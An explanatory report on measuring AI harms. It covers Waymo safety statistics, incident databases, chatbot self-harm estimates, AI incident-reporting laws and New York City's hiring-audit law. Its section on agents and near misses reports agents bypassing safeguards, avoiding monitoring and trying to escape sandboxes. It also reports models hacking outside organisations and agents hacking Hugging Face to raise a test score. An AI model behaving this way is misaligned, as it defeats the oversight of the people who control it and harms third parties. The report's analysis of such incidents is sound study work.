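Waymo publishes its mileage by city and a list of its crashes that researchers can match to the federal reports. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The comparison with human drivers covers crashes regardless of fault.

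| Crash outcome | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The rates and reductions are Waymo's, and the crash counts are calculated from them. The approximate intervals show how far chance alone could have moved the result. They use the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, and don't include any error in the human rate.

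The result for serious injuries depends on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and marks it "unknown" if it can't obtain the report in time. Another three serious crashes would double the count, but the reduction would still be 90 percent.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists its main results as 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes, 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections. The reduction in serious-injury crashes has since risen to 95 percent, but with so few crashes, some of that rise could be due to chance.

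The benefit varies by type of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the numbers were 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48 percent. A driverless car can avoid running red lights, but it has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind.

### Building the human benchmark

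Waymo's researchers estimate human drivers' crash rates from police crash records and official mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles.

They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A collision between two human drivers counts as two crashed vehicles, and the total mileage includes the miles driven by both. Waymo's record likewise includes a crash whenever one of its cars is in a collision. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 would therefore make its cars look almost twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as they are.

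The next adjustment is for location within a city. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does four-fifths of its driving downtown, its benchmark should be 5.2, the average human drivers would have with the same mix of streets. A fleet with 3 injury crashes per million miles would have a rate slightly above the human average before the adjustment and 42 percent below the benchmark after it. Waymo makes this correction using data on where its cars drive, but California's new mileage reports will lack that kind of detail.

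The final adjustment is for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The true share of unreported crashes probably varies from city to city. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

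Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo still can't adjust for the time of day because the official mileage data are annual averages. Its cars also travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. The airbag figures help with this second problem because Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injury crashes.

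### What critics dispute

The average human driver may be too easy a standard. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars, and a city deciding whether robotaxis should replace taxis might prefer to compare them with professional drivers. Waymo says there are no public data on how many miles sober drivers or taxi drivers cover. A study with the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models. This suggests that newer cars explain little of the gap, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of sober or professional driving.

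Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison is fair on those roads because the benchmark comes from similar ones, but it is little evidence of how often the cars would crash on freeways, on rural roads or in snow.

Another concern is that Waymo's own staff choose the methods and calculate the results. Researchers can check the crashes against federal reports, but the mileage comes from Waymo. The company has disclosed more than the law requires, and the chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has praised it for this. SFCTA still considers the public data inadequate for city officials to judge the overall effects of autonomous vehicles. The new quarterly reports will give California's regulator a mileage total to check, but not the breakdown by city.

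A crash rate also omits harm that doesn't involve a collision. SFMTA describes firefighters who arrived at an overturned car with injured people inside and found as many as five or six autonomous vehicles stopped in a line nearby. The crew couldn't tell whether the vehicles would stay still, so they set up barriers to protect themselves and their patients. In other cases the city waited up to 90 minutes for a company to send someone to a stalled vehicle. If a stalled vehicle delays an ambulance, the patient's injury won't appear in Waymo's crash rate. California's new rules require quarterly reports of immobilised vehicles, which may make such harm easier to find.

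### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. The reason is easiest to see for a fleet with no deaths at all. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

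e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

After a driverless fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA put the US rate at about 1.2 per 100 million miles in 2024, so a fleet needs 3 / 1.2 × 100 million = 250 million death-free miles to bring that upper bound down to the human rate. The requirement grows as human drivers get safer, and NHTSA's estimate of 1.06 for the first half of 2025 raises it to about 283 million miles.

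Waymo's 271 million miles don't pass this test because they included at least one death. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo's car didn't cause the crash, but the death still counts because Waymo's comparisons ignore fault for both its own cars and human drivers. One death raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

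| Deaths so far | Miles needed to match 1.2 per 100 million | Miles needed to match 1.06 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 283 million |
| 1 | 395 million | 448 million |
| 2 | 525 million | 594 million |

A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail the test of driving 250 million miles without a death. If its death rate were half the 2024 rate for human drivers, it would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22 percent chance of none. Failing the test therefore does not show that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers.

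The national rate is also a rough benchmark because it includes freeways and rural roads and counts each death once, even if several vehicles were involved. A fair comparison would use fatal crashes per vehicle on the same kinds of city streets, as Waymo does for injuries.

Software updates also make crash rates harder to interpret. At Waymo's reported pace of over 4 million miles a week, driving 250 million miles takes a little over a year. Waymo combines miles from all versions of its system because each version alone would have too few, so the long-run average could look good even if one update was dangerous.

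For now, serious injuries have to serve as a proxy for deaths. This is reasonable if the same abilities prevent both, but a system could handle ordinary traffic well and still fail badly in an unusual situation. Waymo simulated past fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Near misses would provide more data, but California requires reports of hard braking only during testing and on roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour, and San Francisco has very few such roads.

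Regulators can act before there have been enough deaths to show whether driverless cars are safe. SFCTA's advisers separate proof of safety, which requires statistical evidence, from risk management, which limits how many people a company can endanger while that evidence accumulates. SFCTA proposes starting with small fleets and restricted areas, hours and speeds, then relaxing the limits as a company meets its targets.

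### Testing news reports against official records

Driverless cars also make it possible to test how closely the AI Incident Database, which relies on news coverage, follows official records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the database with the collision reports that companies had filed with California's DMV. One of its authors, Sean McGregor, is from the organisation that runs the database, so the team had no obvious reason to want an unfavourable result.

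The team borrowed the idea of phases from epidemiology. A type of harm may have no recorded cases, occur rarely, expand rapidly, or become endemic, meaning it persists at a steady level. Endemic harms can be unmitigated or mitigated, and a well-controlled harm may become rare again. The team used a set of rules to assign each month to one of these six phases, based on the number of incidents and whether it was rising. They applied the rules separately to the two sources.

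The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, which indicates almost no such agreement. The monthly counts were weakly correlated, at 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't produce a significant correlation. The official data contained five abrupt shifts and the database contained three, but only two shifts coincided.

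Sparse data explain some of this. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared. Those months could not have matched the official data, which never fell into the "no recorded cases" phase. The number 85 is puzzling, because the stated period, January 2019 to February 2025, contains only 74 months.

The official data are imperfect too. Abraham and colleagues also divided the incidents in the database by the DMV's mileage figures and found a falling rate. They conclude that the number of incidents is explained by more driving, not more dangerous driving. That may be true, but the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27), and the mileage figures left out commercial service, which was growing quickly.

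The team then read the incident reports directly. They excluded Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising those cars, and looked for events that changed the amount of driverless driving. They identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise on the roads in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. In their view, the two Cruise events matched the most important shifts in the official data, which the statistical method had missed when applied to the database.

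This is encouraging but weak evidence for expert judgment. The experts were the study's own authors, who knew the history of the industry. The closest official shifts, in December 2021 and August 2023, came six months and two months before the events they chose. They also acknowledge that they found changes in the amount of driving, not in the danger per mile. A stronger test would give independent experts the news reports but hide the official data. Driver-assistance systems might suit this test because they have more incidents and companies must report their serious crashes to NHTSA.

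### Deepfakes and other harms without official data

Abraham and colleagues applied similar methods to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. No official count exists, so they adjusted for media attention and for how much people used deepfake tools. They measured attention with Google searches and used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub as a rough proxy for use. The adjusted level of risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed 0.43 standard deviations above its baseline for 43 months.

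The jump remained when they changed the model's settings, which they take as evidence that the signal is sound. But every version relied on the same GitHub proxy, so the result may be reliable without being valid. They link the jump to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, more than a year later. The choice of phase also involved judgment. Under their six-phase rules, the period since March 2022 counted as "endemic and mitigated", but they called it "unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk structurally.

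Without official data, a government can use incidents reported in the news to discover new kinds of harm and learn how they happen. But if the exposure figures are poor, it can't turn the incident count into a harm rate, even with an elaborate statistical model. Better data would have to come from the systems' operators.

A small number of companies operate driverless cars, and they need permits to do so. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its autonomous driving and regulators knew whom to question. People have copied deepfake programs thousands of times and can run them anonymously on their own computers, so no company could report every use or stop it on a regulator's order.

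## Chatbots and self-harm, a diffuse harm that reporting laws miss

The most popular chatbots, unlike deepfake programs, run on the computers of a few large companies, which can study what users write, including messages about suicide or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues note news reports of people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot, and lawsuits alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. The companies could count how often their chatbots respond badly to such messages, but reporting laws mostly don't require it because they cover separate events, each severe enough to stand out.

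### What the laws count

The EU AI Act has the broadest definition of a "serious incident": an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

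Psychological harm can qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists serious psychological disease as a harm to health if it keeps a person from significant activities such as day-to-day functioning. The AI system counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it.

But Article 73 covers only "high-risk" systems, mainly those that firms build into regulated products or use for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. A general chatbot usually isn't high-risk. Its maker may instead have to report under Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones). Those reports go to the Commission's AI Office, and the draft guidance doesn't cover them.

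In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main high-risk rules, including the rules on which systems count as high-risk. They now start in December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for regulated products. The amendment sets no new date for Article 73, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it probably binds almost nobody yet, because the amended Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the main rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the duties on general-purpose models continue.

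American state laws set a much higher threshold for reporting. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares California's SB 53 with the EU AI Act and with DORA, the EU's law on computer failures in the financial sector. New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Formally applies, but probably binds almost nobody yet |
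| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophes (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage), some security breaches and losses of control, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls | In force |
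| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and losses of control | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU, DORA | Financial firms | Major computer incidents, with thresholds such as 100,000 clients affected, 24 hours' duration or €100,000 in losses | In force |

Suppose a student talks to a chatbot about self-harm every night for months and ends up in hospital. The injury is serious enough to meet the EU's definition, but the chatbot's maker may never hear of it. If it does, it must judge whether the student would have been safe without the chatbot. In California and New York, one injury is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. DORA doesn't apply because no financial service failed. If this happened to 10,000 students, each case would raise the same difficulties.

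Even the reports that companies do file may never lead to a public count. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. The same paper names only the EU, California and New York as places with reporting laws specific to AI. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also list China and South Korea, but China's rule concerns illegal content and would not produce a count of injuries.

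Well-designed reporting duties can reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari that found complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent on average when states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by 13 percent. If a definition leaves out a type of harm, companies have little reason to look for it.

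### The stress test

Gomez and colleagues wrote a procedure with eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then tried it on ten incidents.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the event? |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did its developer lose control of it? |
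| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together. |
| 5. Harm | Is there a recognised type of harm, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to cooperate? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted event reveal a fault that other systems or countries share? |

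The procedure sorts incidents into three groups: "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) and "discard". It put five of the ten incidents in "escalate", two in "alert" and three in "discard". The procedure worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. One discarded case concerned a user who carried out a school shooting after OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities, but the AI had not helped cause the attack.

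Psychological harm from chatbots was among the harder cases. No single conversation was severe enough to qualify, and Gomez and colleagues thought it impossible to tell from any one conversation whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. Grouping the conversations under the fourth criterion solved this, and the outcome was "escalate". But they report that the case reached only level 3 in each category of harm, and their procedure has no way to add categories together. By their own rule it should have failed the fifth criterion, so their judgment that the harm was obviously serious seems to have influenced the result.

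The team chose the incidents and made the judgment calls itself, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently. The test is therefore better evidence of how hard such rules are to write than of how good this procedure is. The team's criticism of existing laws is based on their wording, which anyone can check.

Gomez and colleagues find four design patterns in those laws that hide harm. The first is requiring a report only after harm is confirmed. A developer may see a model help a user with a weapon but never learn what the user did next. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

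Judging each incident alone can also hide the scale of a harm. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people per hour. One image might rate a 2 or 3 for severity, while the whole set would rate a 4 or 5. DORA requires financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause, but SB 53 has no such rule.

Some thresholds are also hard to use. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether it has infringed a duty that protects fundamental rights. California's numerical thresholds are clear, but a cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below them. DORA's thresholds lie between these two and use quantities that a bank already records.

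The last pattern matters most for chatbots: the laws assume that harm comes as separate events.

### Standing conditions

Gomez and colleagues use "standing condition" to mean a continuing harm spread across a large population, with no clear start or end and no single incident to isolate. Examples include psychological harm from chatbots and the gradual erosion of reliable information. In a standing condition, unlike a hazard, the harm is already happening.

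OpenAI's own figures suggest the scale. Gomez and colleagues report that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Mengesha and colleagues quote OpenAI as finding explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of 0.15 percent of weekly users. The first figure would have to be at least as high as the second if it included suicidal thoughts, so it probably covers only psychosis and mania. Neither figure shows that ChatGPT caused the distress.

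A rule designed for events must either count such a condition as an incident, which triggers constant alerts that soon become meaningless, or exclude it, in which case regulators never learn about it. Gomez and colleagues propose triggering an alert when the rate, severity or distribution of the harm changes abnormally. Banks already monitor fraud in a similar way, expecting some losses every month and investigating when losses exceed a set tolerance.

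For example, a company might review a random sample of 2,000 conversations about self-harm each week. If the chatbot usually responds badly in 8 percent of them, the company should expect about 160 bad responses, with a standard deviation of about 12 due to chance (√(2,000 × 0.08 × 0.92)). An alert set at three standard deviations above normal would go off at 197. A faulty update that raised the rate to 12 percent would produce about 240 bad responses and set off the alert within a week. A slow rise of 0.1 percentage points a week would take about four months to reach the alert threshold, so the company would also need a rule for sustained increases.

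Three steps would have to come first. Companies would have to agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI measures signs of mental illness while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential". They would have to monitor continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Someone would then have to set the tolerances. If no regulator does, each company will in effect choose its own.

Alerts based on change miss harm that is bad but steady. Gomez and colleagues partly deal with this by also proposing fixed limits for particular harms. A rate can also hold steady while the number of users triples, so these alerts can miss growth in the total harm.

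### Estimating harmful conversations

Mengesha and colleagues begin by defining their question with a template they call SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe). The subject is conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity for harm arises when a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is that the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year, and they compare 2024 with 2025.

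News reports can't answer this question. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after removing duplicates and general articles the team was left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. No company publishes the full number either. The team therefore combined several proxies:

- ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025.
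- About 18 percent of them were in the United States.
- ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main AI chatbots fell from about 75 to 60 percent.
- About 0.15 percent of weekly users had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
- OpenAI's tests imply that 60 percent of responses to such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

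For January 2024, 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75 gives about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots, and 0.15 percent of that is about 50,000 relevant conversations a week. The team estimated the missing months by linear interpolation, added up the conversations for each year and multiplied each total by the share of undesirable responses.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
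| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The harm rate therefore fell by about 44 percent. Mengesha and colleagues print the final step as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but 3/1.7 is about 1.8. The printed fraction is inverted, but their conclusion that the rate fell is correct.

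### The four trajectories

The team then classifies each type of harm by whether its exposure and its harm rate are rising or falling.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect the people still affected |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue the current strategy |

A harm is "unclassifiable" if the data can't establish the direction of either exposure or the harm rate. The case of chatbots and self-harm counts as "mitigating" because exposure rose and the harm rate fell.

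To express their uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. They drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each draw. Of the draws, 58.6 percent were mitigating, 31.6 percent were unclassifiable and 9.8 percent were escalating.

The unclassifiable share is surprisingly large. The stated ranges and the team's rule that a change of less than about 5 percent counts as flat would alone give roughly 82 percent mitigating, 4 percent unclassifiable and 14 percent escalating, so some further rule must be moving more than a quarter of the draws into "unclassifiable". In both the reported and the recalculated shares, a falling rate is about six times as likely as a rising one.

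The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although the team calculated harm from exposure. If the estimated number of users is double the true number, both figures are doubled and the rate doesn't change. The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's assessment of its own responses.

### How far to trust the estimate

The team had no earlier data on the share of undesirable responses, so it assumed a constant 60 percent from January 2024 to July 2025. All of the improvement comes after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Repeating the calculation for each month gives roughly 650,000 harmful conversations in July 2025, 235,000 in August and 125,000 in December. About four-fifths of the harm in 2025 happened before August. By December the monthly number was less than half that of a year earlier, although the yearly total had risen by two-thirds. Mengesha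 and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

The calculation also applies OpenAI's figures to every other company. By late 2025 about 40 percent of use was on other companies' chatbots, and the calculation assumes that these improved in the same months and by the same amount as ChatGPT. If 40 percent of the conversations in 2025 were with chatbots that had not improved at all, the harm rate would be 44 percent and the total about 5.3 million. The rate would still have fallen, but by 27 percent instead of 44 percent.

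An average can also hide harm to the people most at risk. Many of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to chatbots that play a character. These chatbots tend to agree with users instead of challenging them. Character.AI, the largest such service, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Harm could have grown on these services while the overall rate fell, so Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying teenagers and character chatbots separately.

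OpenAI decides what counts as a desirable response and grades its own models. It tested them on "challenging" conversations, which are probably harder than typical ones, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million may be much too high. If they are too high by the same proportion in both years, the fall in the rate is still correct. But if OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do well on the same kind of test, its scores may have improved more than its behaviour with real users. If its behaviour did not improve at all, the total for 2025 would be 12 million × 0.6 = 7.2 million. An independent group could check this by grading a random sample of real conversations, with protections for users' privacy.

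The growth in exposure is uncertain too. The 0.15 percent figure comes from one OpenAI report in October 2025, and the team applied it to both years. In a separate survey, the share of US adults who had used a chatbot for health information doubled to 32 percent between 2024 and 2025. That supports a large increase, though not necessarily a threefold one.

Finally, the estimate counts harmful responses rather than injuries, so a clumsy reply that the user ignores counts as much as one that contributes to a death. It also doesn't subtract harm that chatbots prevented, such as when a response persuades someone to call a crisis line. The same figures imply that desirable responses rose from 1.6 million to 8 million. If even a small share of those prevented an injury, chatbots might have reduced self-harm overall. To find out, researchers would need to know what these users would have done without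 a chatbot, which Mengesha and colleagues accept that a full analysis must include.

### Total harm or harm rate

Total harm is exposure multiplied by the harm rate, so it can grow while the rate falls. Here exposure tripled and the rate fell to 0.56 of its earlier level, so total harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 (3 × 0.56). To keep the total at 2.4 million, the rate would have had to fall to 20 percent.

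The choice of exposure can even reverse the trend. Harm fell by 44 percent per conversation about self-harm but rose by about two-thirds per US resident, because the population hardly changed. A rising rate with flat exposure counts as "escalating" on Mengesha and colleagues' grid. SORT makes the choice of exposure visible, but its users still have to decide which exposure to use.

A government should track both the total and the rate. The total is the better guide to how serious the problem is and how much help people need, because a hospital has to treat every patient however many safe conversations took place elsewhere. The rate is better for comparing companies or versions of a chatbot, because it accounts for differences in use. It can mislead if companies decide for themselves which conversations count towards it. A company that began to count mildly sad conversations as "seeking support"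 would lower its rate without preventing any harmful responses.

If the total and the rate lead to different conclusions, the government should use the total to decide whether to act, and can use the rate to help decide how. Mengesha and colleagues suggest limiting access or deployment when exposure drives the harm, and changing the harmful mechanism when the rate does. Their own case study doesn't fit this neatly, because growing use drove the increase in harm, but better responses seem to have reduced it within months without keeping anyone from using a chatbot.

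### AI agents and near misses

In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had behaved problematically (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Many involved agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. For example, agents had bypassed safeguards, tried to avoid monitoring, or tried to escape from a sandbox (a closed testing environment).

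This number covers tests and real use, including both successful and unsuccessful attempts. In some tests, the companies were deliberately trying to make models misbehave. According to Mills's unnamed sources, most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. Marcus (2026) repeated the number under the headline *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, which makes it sound like a count of casualties, though he noted the caveat and asked about the remaining incidents.

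Narrower definitions produced much smaller numbers in the same summer.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* | Incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked outside organisations, found in a review of more than 141,000 test runs | 3 |
| Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) | Actions by two models that the UK's AI Security Institute documented | 19 |
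| Mills | Problematic behaviour of any kind, successful or not, in tests or real use | Tens of thousands |

Most of the difference probably comes from near misses and harmless tests. Mills reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of tests that were impossible to complete without escaping. At that rate, 141,000 ordinary runs would have included about 2,100 attempts, compared with three actual break-ins. The real rate in ordinary runs is presumably lower, but companies conduct hundreds of thousands of runs or more, so even a low rate would produce many attempts.

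Other industries have similar ratios. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18 percent caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. A hospital that started counting near misses could therefore suddenly appear several times, or even hundreds of times, more dangerous.

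The definition of a near miss also matters. The AI Incident Database usually leaves out cases in which a system's own safeguard worked, so it would probably exclude many failed escapes from a sandbox. An engineer might still want to record those failed escapes, because they show what a model tries to do when it has the chance.

The laws treat agent incidents unevenly. In the most serious case so far, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Under California's law, an incident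 in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls can be reportable before anyone is hurt, but most other triggers require harm.

Near misses are worth collecting because serious harm is rare and each near miss teaches investigators something. A regulator should publish them separately from harm, along with the number of test runs, since a company that doubles its testing will find about twice as many near misses even if its models haven't changed.

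Companies also need a reason to report near misses honestly. American aviation has a voluntary reporting system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and the aviation regulator mostly can't use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as cooperative as airlines, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models. If a regulator penalised developers for the raw number of near misses, the easiest way to lower that number would be to run fewer tests.

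## Equity in single decisions and New York City's audits of hiring software

No one can tell from a single rejection whether hiring software discriminates. As with harmful replies from chatbots, the evidence is in the rates across many cases, which most companies don't publish. New York City was the first place to require employers to publish them.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank, classify or recommend applicants for a job or promotion. Enforcement began in July 2023. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer who gives the software's score and an interviewer's rating equal weight is therefore exempt, but would be covered if the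 score counted slightly more. Software that finds candidates before they apply is also exempt.

An independent auditor must have examined the software within the past year. The auditor can't have helped build, sell or use it, and can't have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The city doesn't approve auditors, though, and the vendor may arrange the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

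The employer must then post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and selection rate for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the software. Fines reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

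### The impact ratio

The main number in each audit is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If software advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 30%/40% = 0.75. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination.

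Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to act on the results, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software. Other laws still prohibit discrimination. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, New York State has amended its own. Employers there may have to show that a practice with unequal effects is a business necessity and that no less discriminatory practice would meet that need. A published ratio could therefore help someone sue the employer.

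Some software scores applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, and uses these shares in place of selection rates. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object in *Auditing the Audits* that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, made up of 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

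### Small and overlapping groups

A few applicants can change a small group's ratio substantially. In one of the city's worked examples, software advances 215 of 412 white men, the most-selected group, and 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, so the women's ratio is 0.79. Advancing one more of these women would raise the ratio to 0.90, and advancing one fewer would lower it to 0.68. In another example, two of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.67. One more woman above the median would raise it to 1.00, and one fewer would lower it to 0.33.

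Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This is an odd rule, because the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people in the group, not on their share of the total. An auditor could omit the 17 women in the example, who are 0.7 percent of the 2,571 applicants, but would have to include the four women, who are 2.4 percent of 168. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people, which is easily enough for a reliable rate.

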